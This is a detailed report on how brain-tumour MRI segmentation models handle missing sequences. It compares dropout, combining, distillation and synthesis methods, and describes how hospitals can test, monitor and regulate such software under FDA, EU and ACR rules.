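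Every patient in Pemberton and colleagues' study had T1ce and at least one of T2 and FLAIR, so hospitals can't use the results to judge how the networks would perform on patients missing T1ce or missing both T2 and FLAIR. Pemberton and colleagues also didn't test the same networks without dropout training, so it's unclear how much of the networks' success came from dropout and how much from training on hospital scans. Eijgelaar and colleagues' earlier experiment suggests that the hospital scans contributed a good deal.

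### Networks that combine whatever is available

A network trained with channel dropout still receives zeros in place of a missing channel. HeMIS, published in 2016, and its later version, U-HeMIS, avoid this by giving each image its own branch and combining the branches' feature maps using the mean and variance across the available images.

Suppose the HeMIS branches for T1, T1ce, T2 and FLAIR give one voxel the feature values 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8. The mean is 0.65. Without FLAIR, HeMIS averages the other three values, and the mean is 0.60. If a blank FLAIR is treated as a real image and its branch outputs zero, the mean drops to 0.45. This is one way the method can fail when the list of available images is wrong, as U-HeMIS did on stroke lesions in the Edinburgh test.

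Averaging has other weaknesses. *Medical Image Segmentation on MRI Images with Missing Modalities* (Azad, Khosravi and colleagues, 2022) points out that HeMIS needs to know which sequence each image is, and that the mean and variance don't always capture enough information. *PIMMS* (2018) addressed the first problem by adding a classifier that estimates the sequence type before a HeMIS-style network runs. *Hetero-Modal Variational Encoder-Decoder for Joint Modality Completion and Segmentation* (2019) addressed the second with a network called U-HVED, which describes each image's features as a probability distribution, so an image with uncertain features can count for less. U-HVED also reconstructs the missing images while it draws the outline.

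Later designs learned how to weigh the images. RFNet (2021) does so separately for different tumour regions, and mmFormer (2022) uses a transformer to relate distant parts of different images. *Uni-Encoder Meets Multi-Encoders* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces UniME, which is trained in two stages. The first stage hides each image with 50% probability, hides 75% of the small blocks in the remaining images, and trains a transformer to reconstruct the whole set. A learned placeholder marks the hidden parts, which distinguishes them from areas of average brightness. The second stage adds a separate network for each image to supply fine detail, and trains the whole model to segment.

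The average Dice for the enhancing tumour over the fifteen subsets rose from 0.688 with only the separate networks to 0.726 with an untrained transformer added, and to 0.756 with the pretrained one.

The UniME team retrained the older networks and tested them all on the same BraTS 2023 patients:

| Network | Whole tumour, all images | Whole tumour, no FLAIR | Enhancing tumour, all images | Enhancing tumour, no T1ce |
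|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeMIS | 0.791 | 0.608 | 0.677 | 0.188 |
| U-HVED | 0.897 | 0.866 | 0.787 | 0.462 |
| RFNet | 0.920 | 0.885 | 0.836 | 0.571 |
| mmFormer | 0.917 | 0.884 | 0.831 | 0.544 |
| UniME | 0.931 | 0.906 | 0.880 | 0.659 |

Ten years of work have nearly eliminated the drop in score when FLAIR is missing. The drop when T1ce is missing is still above 0.2, which fits the view that a network without a contrast image has to predict enhancement from the other images. With T1ce alone, UniME scored 0.870 on the enhancing tumour and 0.901 on the core, almost as well as with all four images.

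These papers mostly compare flexible networks with one another, but models dedicated to a single subset of channels have scored higher. Ruffle and colleagues' ordinary nnU-Nets, each trained on one subset, scored 0.790 on the enhancing tumour without T1ce and 0.907 on the whole tumour with T1 alone. UniME, a flexible network, scored 0.659 and 0.831. Both teams used 1,251 BraTS cases, but they split them differently and may have scored them differently, which may explain part of the gap.

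Scores that stay stable when images are missing can also mislead. Guo and colleagues report that AMGFormer's Dice on the enhancing tumour stayed between 0.670 and 0.675 across all fifteen subsets of images in BraTS 2018. Another network, M2FTrans, scored 0.806 with all four images. AMGFormer therefore gained almost nothing from T1ce, and most patients would be better off with M2FTrans, even though it is less stable. On BraTS 2021, the lowest score Guo and colleagues report across the subsets was 0.842, well above what Ruffle and colleagues' dedicated model reached without T1ce. That test should be repeated before a hospital relies on the result.

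### Learning from a teacher that has every image

Distillation gives the network a second source of guidance during training. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Modality Left Behind*, use it in a network called AdaMM:

1. A teacher network receives all four images and calculates tumour probabilities for every voxel.
2. A student network receives the same patient with some images blank.
3. Training penalises the student for differing from the expert outline, from the teacher's probabilities and from the teacher's internal features.
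4. The hospital runs only the student, so it never needs the complete set.

The teacher's probabilities carry more information than the expert's yes-or-no labels. For example, a probability of 0.6 at a border voxel indicates that the classification is uncertain. But the student also learns the teacher's mistakes, and *D3Seg* warns that distillation depends heavily on how reliable the teacher is. The student also can't recover information that the remaining images don't contain. Without T1ce, it can at best learn what the teacher usually predicts for tumours that look similar in the other images.

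AdaMM includes a small classifier that estimates whether each kind of tumour tissue is present. If the probability is 0.5 or less, the software deletes every voxel of that tissue from the segmentation. This removes false detections, but it calls for caution when T1ce is missing. The estimate for enhancing tumour is then a guess, and one false negative would erase the whole enhancing region.

Zhu and colleagues compared six families of methods on BraTS 2024, including dropout, synthesis and distillation, and concluded that distillation was best. Averaged over the subsets, AdaMM scored 0.839 on the whole tumour and 0.645 on the core, while RFNet scored 0.786 and 0.479. But in the UniME team's tests on BraTS 2024, RFNet averaged 0.846 and 0.712, better than AdaMM did. The two teams tested different patients and may have treated patients without a tumour core differently. Still, RFNet's core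 score differed by 0.23 between the two studies, which is more than most of the differences between methods.

UniME also scored much lower when another group trained it. Its developers report a whole-tumour Dice of 0.827 with T1ce alone on BraTS 2024. In the Hanoi comparison, which drew partly on BraTS 2024, it scored no more than 0.329 with the same input. A published ranking therefore depends heavily on who trained the competing methods, and a hospital should choose between methods by testing them on its own patients.

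### Generating the missing image

Synthesis replaces the missing channel with an artificial image. For example, a generator learns to produce a FLAIR image from T1, T1ce and T2 by training on patients who have all four, adjusting its weights to reduce the difference between its output and the real FLAIR. Some generators train against a second network that learns to distinguish real images from artificial ones, and others are diffusion models. When a patient has no FLAIR, the hospital generates one from the three real images and passes all four to its segmentation program.

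Early results from generating missing sequences were poor. Azad and colleagues describe one experiment in which a generated sequence did no better than filling the channel with zeros, and another network that made errors when generating T1ce.

The BraTS challenge now has a task for synthesising a missing image. *Multi-modal Contrastive Learning for Tumor-specific Missing Modality Synthesis* (2025) describes the 2023 edition, which drew on the BraTS 2021 collection. Teams trained on 1,251 patients with complete image sets, and the organisers withheld one image from each of 219 validation and 570 test patients. The organisers also run a leading segmentation program on the completed sets and measure Dice, according to *Multi-modal brain MRI synthesis based on SwinUNETR* (2025), which describes one team's entry. In that team's own tests, its generator reproduced T1 best, followed by T2, and did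 less well on FLAIR and T1ce, the two images whose loss does the most harm.

Work from 2026 reports segmentation gains from using generated images. *Segmentation-Assisted Brain MRI Synthesis with Cross-Image Multi-Contrast Feature Memory Bank Retrieval Augmentation* (2026) fed generated images to a U-Net trained on complete scans, for all fourteen combinations of missing channels, and its method had the highest average accuracy. *Towards Personalized Multi-Modal MRI Synthesis across Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) found that adding a generated image gave better results than leaving it out for both gliomas and strokes, with a notable gain from a generated ADC map. *Exploiting Completeness Perception with Diffusion Transformer for Unified 3D MRI Synthesis* (2026) kept only one real image and generated the other three.

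Most of these comparisons test synthesis against an empty slot, which is easy to beat, or against other generators. Synthesis needs to be compared with a dedicated model, because a generated FLAIR adds no new measurement of the patient. In Munich, the dedicated model came within 0.02 of the complete-scan score, which leaves little room for synthesis to do better.

Synthesis is still useful when a hospital can't retrain its segmentation program, because the hospital can generate the missing input and leave the program unchanged. Generators can also learn from scans that experts haven't outlined, which are far more common. *D3Seg* is a compromise for developers. It generates only the internal features of a missing T1ce or FLAIR, not a full artificial scan that someone could mistake for a real one.

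### Invented and erased lesions

A generator can add a lesion the patient doesn't have or remove a real one. It learned how FLAIR or T1ce usually looks given the other images, and an unusual patient may not follow that pattern. A generated T1ce could show a faintly enhancing tumour with a bright rim, or omit a small metastasis that is visible only after contrast.

The usual quality scores barely change when a generator makes such errors. A lesion of 0.5 mL occupies about 0.04% of a 1.4-litre brain, so a generator could erase it and still score almost perfectly on average brightness. The Dice score also changes little if the patient has another, larger tumour. The generator can make the gap look like ordinary brain, and *BraTS orchestrator* distributes other programs designed to replace tumours with healthy-looking tissue. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here reports how many lesions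 its generator invented or erased.

A generated image also makes segmentation errors harder to detect. If the generator leaves out some oedema, the segmentation program will probably leave it out too, and a reader who compares the outline with the generated FLAIR will not see the error. The hospital should therefore label generated images clearly, keep them out of the diagnostic archive, and have readers check outlines only against real images.

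### One forgiving model, or several exact ones?

A hospital with software that can identify usable images could use routing, which means keeping a dedicated model for each common subset of channels and sending each patient's images to the matching model. Alternatively, it could run one dropout-trained model on every patient.

Dedicated models are slightly more accurate when there is plenty of complete training data. In the Edinburgh study by Phitidis and colleagues, they averaged 0.515 over the fifteen subsets of channels and both kinds of lesion, while three flexible networks averaged 0.501 to 0.506. The study saved a separate best version of each flexible network for every subset, which favoured those networks in the comparison. A hospital running a single version might see a slightly wider gap.

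The result reversed when the training data had gaps. In a second experiment, only 11 of the 103 training patients kept all four images, and the rest kept one each. A dedicated model for FLAIR and T2 could learn from only those 11 patients, whereas a flexible network could learn from all 103. The dropout-trained U-Net averaged 0.589 on white matter lesions and 0.370 on strokes, compared with 0.555 and 0.291 for the dedicated models. In a third experiment, every patient had T1 and one other image, and the flexible networks still worked on combinations that were absent from the training data. This favors a flexible model for hospitals whose own archives have many missing images.

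The case against routing rests on what happens when it goes wrong. Öchsner and colleagues argue that if the software mistakes a useless FLAIR for a good one, it sends the patient to the standard model, which may fail catastrophically. The Munich figures give a rough break-even point. Without FLAIR, the dedicated model's whole-tumour Dice was typically 0.006 higher than the dropout-trained model's, which was 0.311 higher than the standard model's. If routing goes wrong for a share r of the patients without a usable FLAIR, the gain and the loss cancel out when:

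r = 0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.311) ≈ 2%

Routing lowers accuracy overall when its error rate is above about 2%. Some image classifiers have a higher error rate than that, although they often err by rejecting a good image, which is safer than accepting a bad one.

The calculation assumes that a spoiled FLAIR harms the standard model as much as an empty one and doesn't harm the dropout-trained model at all, but nobody has measured either effect. Öchsner and colleagues write that their model degrades gracefully when FLAIR is of uncertain quality, but they tested only perfect images and zero-filled ones. They also acknowledge that a degraded FLAIR might still influence the outline unless a check catches it.

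As a remedy, Phitidis and colleagues corrupted about half of the training images chosen for removal instead of removing them. They used heavy noise, blur or extreme contrast, without flagging the corruption to the network. They then replaced FLAIR with strong noise in the test patients. The U-Net's score fell from 0.579 with FLAIR correctly blanked to 0.565 on white matter lesions, and from 0.406 to 0.382 on strokes. When only T1 was real and the other three images were noise, its score on white matter lesions fell more, from 0.520 to 0.440.

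The score of the paper's own network, MMAR, fell only from 0.520 to 0.518 in that harder test. MMAR can weight each image differently at different locations, so it can use the clean half of a partly spoiled scan, and training penalises it for giving weight to a ruined image. However, the test used extreme, artificial noise, and mild motion blur, which is harder to recognise, may be more dangerous.

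Combining the two approaches makes sense for most hospitals with mixed scans. An input check tests whether FLAIR is usable, and the same dropout-trained model runs either way, with the channel blanked if FLAIR fails the check. An error in the check then can't send a scan to a model that was never trained with missing channels. If it is unclear whether FLAIR is usable, the software can run the model with and without it and refer the case for human review if the outlines differ. Dedicated models make more sense where the protocol is fixed, such as at a clinic that never acquires FLAIR.

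### When no fallback is acceptable

Some decisions depend on the missing information, which generated images can't supply. Without T1ce, no model can confirm that an enhancing tumour has grown, shrunk or disappeared. In acute stroke, FLAIR can't replace the diffusion images.

Even with a good fallback, comparing tumour volumes over time needs care. If April's scan lacks FLAIR, staff should also remeasure January's scan with FLAIR blanked, using the same dropout-trained model, so that both volumes come from the same channels. The error for one patient can still reach about 22 mL in either direction, which is 37% of a 60 mL tumour and almost enough to count as progression. For small tumours, only a rescan is a sound basis for changing treatment.

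The table's recommendations are for settings where a clinician reviews every outline that affects care. "Trained for the gap" means either a model trained specifically for the channels that remain, or a dropout-trained or subset-combining network that has been tested on those channels. The recommendations are judgements based on the accuracy results and the clinical uses of each region. No trial has compared these choices in patients.

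| Missing | Purpose | First choice | If that is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR | Measuring enhancing tumour in glioblastoma | Model trained for the gap | Outline by hand |
| FLAIR | Following non-enhancing tumour, or any glioma treated with bevacizumab | Rescan | Outline by hand on T2; no automatic volume |
| FLAIR | Radiotherapy target that includes oedema | Rescan | Model trained for the gap, with the edge checked on T2 |
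| T1ce | Treatment response, radiotherapy or surgery that depends on enhancing tumour | Contrast scan | No fallback: don't report an enhancing outline |
| T1ce | Whole-tumour volumes for research | Model trained for the gap | Leave the patient out and report how many |
| T1 | Any purpose before surgery | Model trained for the gap | Outline by hand |
| T1 | Enhancing tumour after surgery | Model trained for the gap, after a radiologist rules out blood | Wait for the next complete scan |
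| T2 | Any | Model trained for the gap | Outline by hand |
| T2 and FLAIR | Surgical navigation to the tumour core | Model trained for T1ce alone | Outline by hand |
| T2 and FLAIR | Oedema or whole-tumour volume | Rescan | No fallback |
| DWI and ADC | Acute stroke | Rescan | No fallback |

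## How should a hospital monitor the problem over time?

Every fallback depends on staff or software detecting that an image is missing. A check that works when the hospital installs the software can fail later, after staff replace a scanner, shorten a protocol or rename a series. Monitoring has to catch these failures even though most patients will have no expert outline to compare with the model's. Statistics pooled across all patients will usually miss them.

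### Why overall figures miss it

Suppose a hospital runs a standard model on all its glioma patients, and 5% of them start to arrive without FLAIR. The whole-tumour scores from the Munich test, treated here as averages, give:

0.95 × 0.955 + 0.05 × 0.604 = 0.937

The average falls by only 0.018, even though the outline now misses most of the oedema in one patient in 20. The median would fall even less, because nearly all the failures lie far below it.

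A hospital that scored 40 outlines a month would struggle to see this drop. If Dice varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average of 40 outlines has a standard error of 0.10 ÷ √40 = 0.016, so chance alone would often move the average by that much.

Other overall figures hide the failure in the same way. The correction rates in this table are invented, and the volume errors assume that the model has no bias on complete scans.

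| Measure | Every scan complete | 5% without FLAIR, all patients | 5% without FLAIR, those patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-tumour Dice | 0.955 | 0.937 | 0.604 |
| Enhancing-tumour Dice | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.924 |
| Average volume error | 0 mL | −2.3 mL | −45.6 mL |
| Outlines that reviewers correct | 10% | 12% | 50% |

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the Mayo Clinic. A program that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often through much of 2024, but the running average of its failure rate stayed below 5%. The failures looked unrelated until the team grouped them by scanner. Many came from new photon-counting CT scanners, whose images were often too large or too thinly sliced for the program. Staff at least knew about these failures, because the program produced no outline.

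### Testing the software at installation

A hospital can find out how its software handles a missing image before any patient depends on it. The manufacturer's tests can't fully show this, because the result also depends on how the hospital names, stores and routes its images. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* argues for taking the same local approach to imaging AI that hospitals take to antibiotic resistance. Hospitals compile their own tables of which drugs work against their bacteria, because bacteria elsewhere may respond differently.

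The subset test measures accuracy, whereas an installation test records what the software does:

1. Choose about 30 past exams that contain every required image, covering each scanner and protocol in use.
2. Send copies through the normal route to a test version of the software, and save the outlines.
3. Remove one series from each copy and send the exams again. Repeat this for every required channel, and for any combination that the hospital's patients often lack.
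4. Record whether the software stops, warns or carries on, and where any message appears.
5. If the software produces an outline, compare its volumes with the saved ones.
6. Repeat the test with a nearly blank file, a FLAIR series under an unfamiliar name, and a plain T1 labelled as T1ce.

| Result | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|
| The software stops and shows the reason | Arrange a fallback and count how often this happens |
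| It stops, but records the reason only in a log file | Send the message to someone who will read it |
| It switches to another model | Test that model on the remaining channels |
| It produces an outline with a warning | Check that the warning stays with the outline and with any exported volume |
| It produces an outline with no warning | Block incomplete exams before they reach the software |

A test of 30 exams can't rule out an occasional silent failure. If the software failed to stop on 10% of exams without FLAIR, it would still have a 4% chance (0.9^30) of stopping on all 30. Using varied exams matters more than using many, since a fault may affect only one scanner or one way of naming the series. The hospital should repeat the test after each software update, new scanner or protocol change.

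Mayo's team does part of this during a limited rollout. It confirms that its routing rules include the required series, and then volunteer radiologists try the program in their ordinary work. Cook and colleagues don't describe a test in which the team deliberately withheld a series.

### What to record for each patient

Once the software is in use, the hospital needs a record of what the model received for each patient:

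- the series in each slot, or the filler if there was none
- the reason for any gap: nobody acquired the image, the software didn't find it, or a check rejected it
- the scanner, its settings and the series description
- the model and version that ran
- the volume of each tumour region
- whether the reviewer accepted, corrected or rejected the outline

The remedy for a missing channel depends on why it is missing. If nobody acquired FLAIR, the hospital may have to change its imaging protocol, but if the scan exists and the software didn't find it, someone has to correct the search rule.

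The record should include eligible patients for whom the software never ran. Otherwise, if a hospital's routing rules discard incomplete exams, the record would show none.

A change in the images may not appear in the header fields. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) describes two CT reconstruction methods that behave very differently but carry the same header label, "STANDARD". A hospital can guard against this by also recording simple measurements of each image, such as the spread of its brightness and its motion score.

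### Charts and alerts

Statistical process control, a method from manufacturing, sets limits for normal variation and raises an alert when a figure crosses them. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes its use for tracking both the inputs and the results of medical AI. For the share of patients without FLAIR, a common upper limit is:

p + 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the usual share and n is the number of patients in the period. With p = 5% and 40 patients a month, the limit is 15.3%, so the chart raises an alert when seven or more patients lack FLAIR. It would do so in the first month if a new protocol dropped FLAIR altogether. A rise from two such patients a month to four would not trigger an alert.

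The chart also treats whatever was happening at the start as normal. If 5% of patients have always lacked FLAIR and the standard model has always run on them, the chart will never raise an alert. The hospital therefore also needs a fixed rule that even one case of the standard model running with a filled slot should trigger an investigation.

A problem takes longer to show up in tumour volumes. If the volumes have a standard deviation of 60 mL, an average error of −46 mL would stand out from normal variation only after about 16 patients without FLAIR, which would take eight months at two such patients a month. The hospital would also have to rule out that these patients really had smaller tumours. Charting the ratio of oedema to core could show the problem sooner.

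Correction rates are also more useful when the hospital separates them by subset. A high rate among patients without FLAIR is a clear warning, but a low rate may mean only that reviewers are accepting bad outlines. Mayo keeps the corrected outlines for three of its programs and examines how the Dice score between the original and corrected versions varies with scanner settings. Physicians tend to correct too little, so a Dice score calculated this way will usually be too high.

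An audit of randomly chosen cases can find problems that nobody has noticed. For programs that report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection. But a small random sample may include no incomplete scans. If 5% of patients lack FLAIR, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of including none of them. For tumour outlines, it is better to sample complete and incomplete scans separately, for example ten of each per quarter. To avoid automation bias, the auditor should draw an outline before seeing the model's.

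Some alerts should come before any patient is affected. Mayo's software sends one when a new scanner model appears or a setting falls outside its previous range. A new series description should also trigger an alert. Better still, MRI staff can tell the AI team about a planned protocol change, so that the team can repeat the installation test before the change takes effect.

### What hospitals have found

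Monitoring of this kind is still uncommon, though two hospital groups have published useful numbers. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current practice as often manual, reactive and ad hoc, relying on informal feedback, occasional audits or reports of harm.

Mayo had 17 of its own imaging programs in clinical use, which together ran more than 10,000 times a week. Weekly counts of those runs revealed two failures. A program that maps nerve pathways on MRI stopped running because someone had changed the series description, so its routing rule no longer found the images. A prostate program stopped after a change in the computer systems. Before the team expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of such problems from radiologists who noticed a missing result.

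A count of runs can miss serious failures. The nerve-pathway program averages 29 runs a week. If the count varies as random arrivals do, its standard deviation is √29, or about 5.4, and the lower limit on a control chart, three standard deviations below the average, is about 13. More than half the runs could disappear before the count crossed that limit. If a program filled in a missing channel and still produced a result, the count wouldn't fall at all, and no radiologist would call about a missing result.

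The second group runs PACS-AI, an open platform installed at six Canadian hospitals. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes three programs that analyse X-ray videos of the heart's arteries at the Montreal Heart Institute. Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the platform started 607 jobs, of which 92 (15.2%) failed, all because the study contained no series of the type the program needed. The platform rejected these studies before the program ran, and its worklist shows a reason whenever a program doesn't run.

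That is the right behaviour for a missing input, and the count shows how often it can matter. But 15.2% may overstate how often images went missing, since some of those studies may never have been meant to include the required views.

The same hospital collected 638 ratings from clinicians over 13 weeks. In 19 of the 140 negative ratings, clinicians cited the wrong series or the wrong side of the body. Some unsuitable inputs therefore probably passed the check, although Kadoury and colleagues don't separate the two complaints. The ratings covered only 14.9% of the reports, and clinicians reviewed flagged cases more often than others, so the hospital can't use these 19 ratings to estimate how often such errors occur across all patients.

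The Montreal group counted missing inputs directly, and the Mayo group detected them through falling run counts. Neither group reports how accurate a program was when one of several channels was missing.

The 19 complaints are also the closest thing in these studies to incident reports about wrong images, and none describes harm to patients. Official incident databases are likely to undercount the problem. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that reporting rates for medical devices are typically low, and staff can't report a failure they never notice. Even when someone notices a bad outline, they may report it as a general fault of the model unless they list the images it received.

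### Who is responsible in the United States

The FDA's main guidance on managing AI devices after sale was still a draft in October 2026. The agency published the draft in January 2025, gave it second-tier priority for fiscal 2026, and then made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027, as Taylor reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). The draft isn't binding, and the final text may differ.

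Under the FDA draft, a device's labelling should describe the model's inputs and, where relevant, the compatible scanners and acceptable acquisition protocols. If losing an input may prevent the device from producing an output, the labelling should also explain how the loss could affect performance. This wording covers a program that stops when FLAIR is missing, but it doesn't clearly cover one that fills the missing channel and produces an outline anyway.

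The FDA also warns that good results in some subgroups can hide poor results in others. The groupings it suggests include patient characteristics, hospital and equipment, but not which images are available. Where the risk justifies it, manufacturers should also test how well a model performs when its input changes in reasonably foreseeable ways. A missing sequence is foreseeable, so a reviewer could ask for a subset test.

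The draft recommends that manufacturers make plans to monitor performance after sale. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA typically doesn't require such plans for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which is for products similar to one already on the market. It may require them for new types of device or those that need full premarket approval.

In August 2025, the FDA issued final guidance on how manufacturers can get advance permission for planned updates (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A manufacturer could perhaps add a model trained for missing channels without a new application if the FDA had already agreed to that change.

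### Who is responsible in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, the Act's first substantive amendment according to the National Law Review. Cooley reports that the deadline for AI in medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the amendment also addresses overlaps between the Act and medical device law.

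Article 13 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a system's instructions to specify its input data where appropriate. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system to ensure, as far as it controls the input data, that they suit the system's purpose. A hospital decides which sequences to acquire and which series to send, so it would probably share responsibility for a missing FLAIR. Neither article specifies what the software must do when an input is absent.

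Article 72 of the EU AI Act covers monitoring after sale. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes a way to do this that includes tracking changes in the input, the distribution of outputs and how often physicians override the system. It also recommends that manufacturers and hospitals explicitly divide these tasks in their contracts.

### Professional standards and registries

The American College of Radiology approved its first practice standard for imaging AI in 2026, jointly with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The resolution text of the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence* covers much of what a hospital would need to detect missing channels:

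- Before full use, radiologists test the software on local images from different scanners and protocols, with a range of image quality.
- Afterwards, the practice monitors whether its routing rules work, along with accuracy, calibration, drift and results in subgroups.
- It records when users accept, reject or override an output.
- It decides in advance who can take the software offline.
- Medical physicists check the inputs and assess the effects of changes to protocols or equipment.

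The standard has no specific test for a missing sequence. It encourages, but doesn't require, manufacturers to disclose which data the model used and why it rejected an input. It also places final responsibility for care on the practice and the physicians who use the software, although the college states that the document isn't a legal standard of care.

The college also runs Assess-AI, a registry that compares AI results with labels taken from radiology reports and collects patient and scan details. That comparison might not reveal missing oedema, because if the report describes a glioma and the software outlines one, the two could count as agreeing even when the outline is far too small. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* criticises such programmes more broadly for tracking outputs and header data without establishing whether the images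 themselves have changed.

Hospitals can already earn voluntary recognition through the college's ARCH-AI programme, which requires a governance team, testing and an inventory of AI tools. The college expected its council to approve formal accreditation in spring 2027, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists patterns of missing data among the things to monitor, but it covers healthcare AI in general and gives no procedure for scans.

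Because the rules are this general, a hospital should settle the details in its purchase contract. The manufacturer should state which series the software requires, what it does when each one is missing, and whether every result lists the images used. The contract should also require notice before any update that changes any of these details, and name the person at the hospital who receives the notice.
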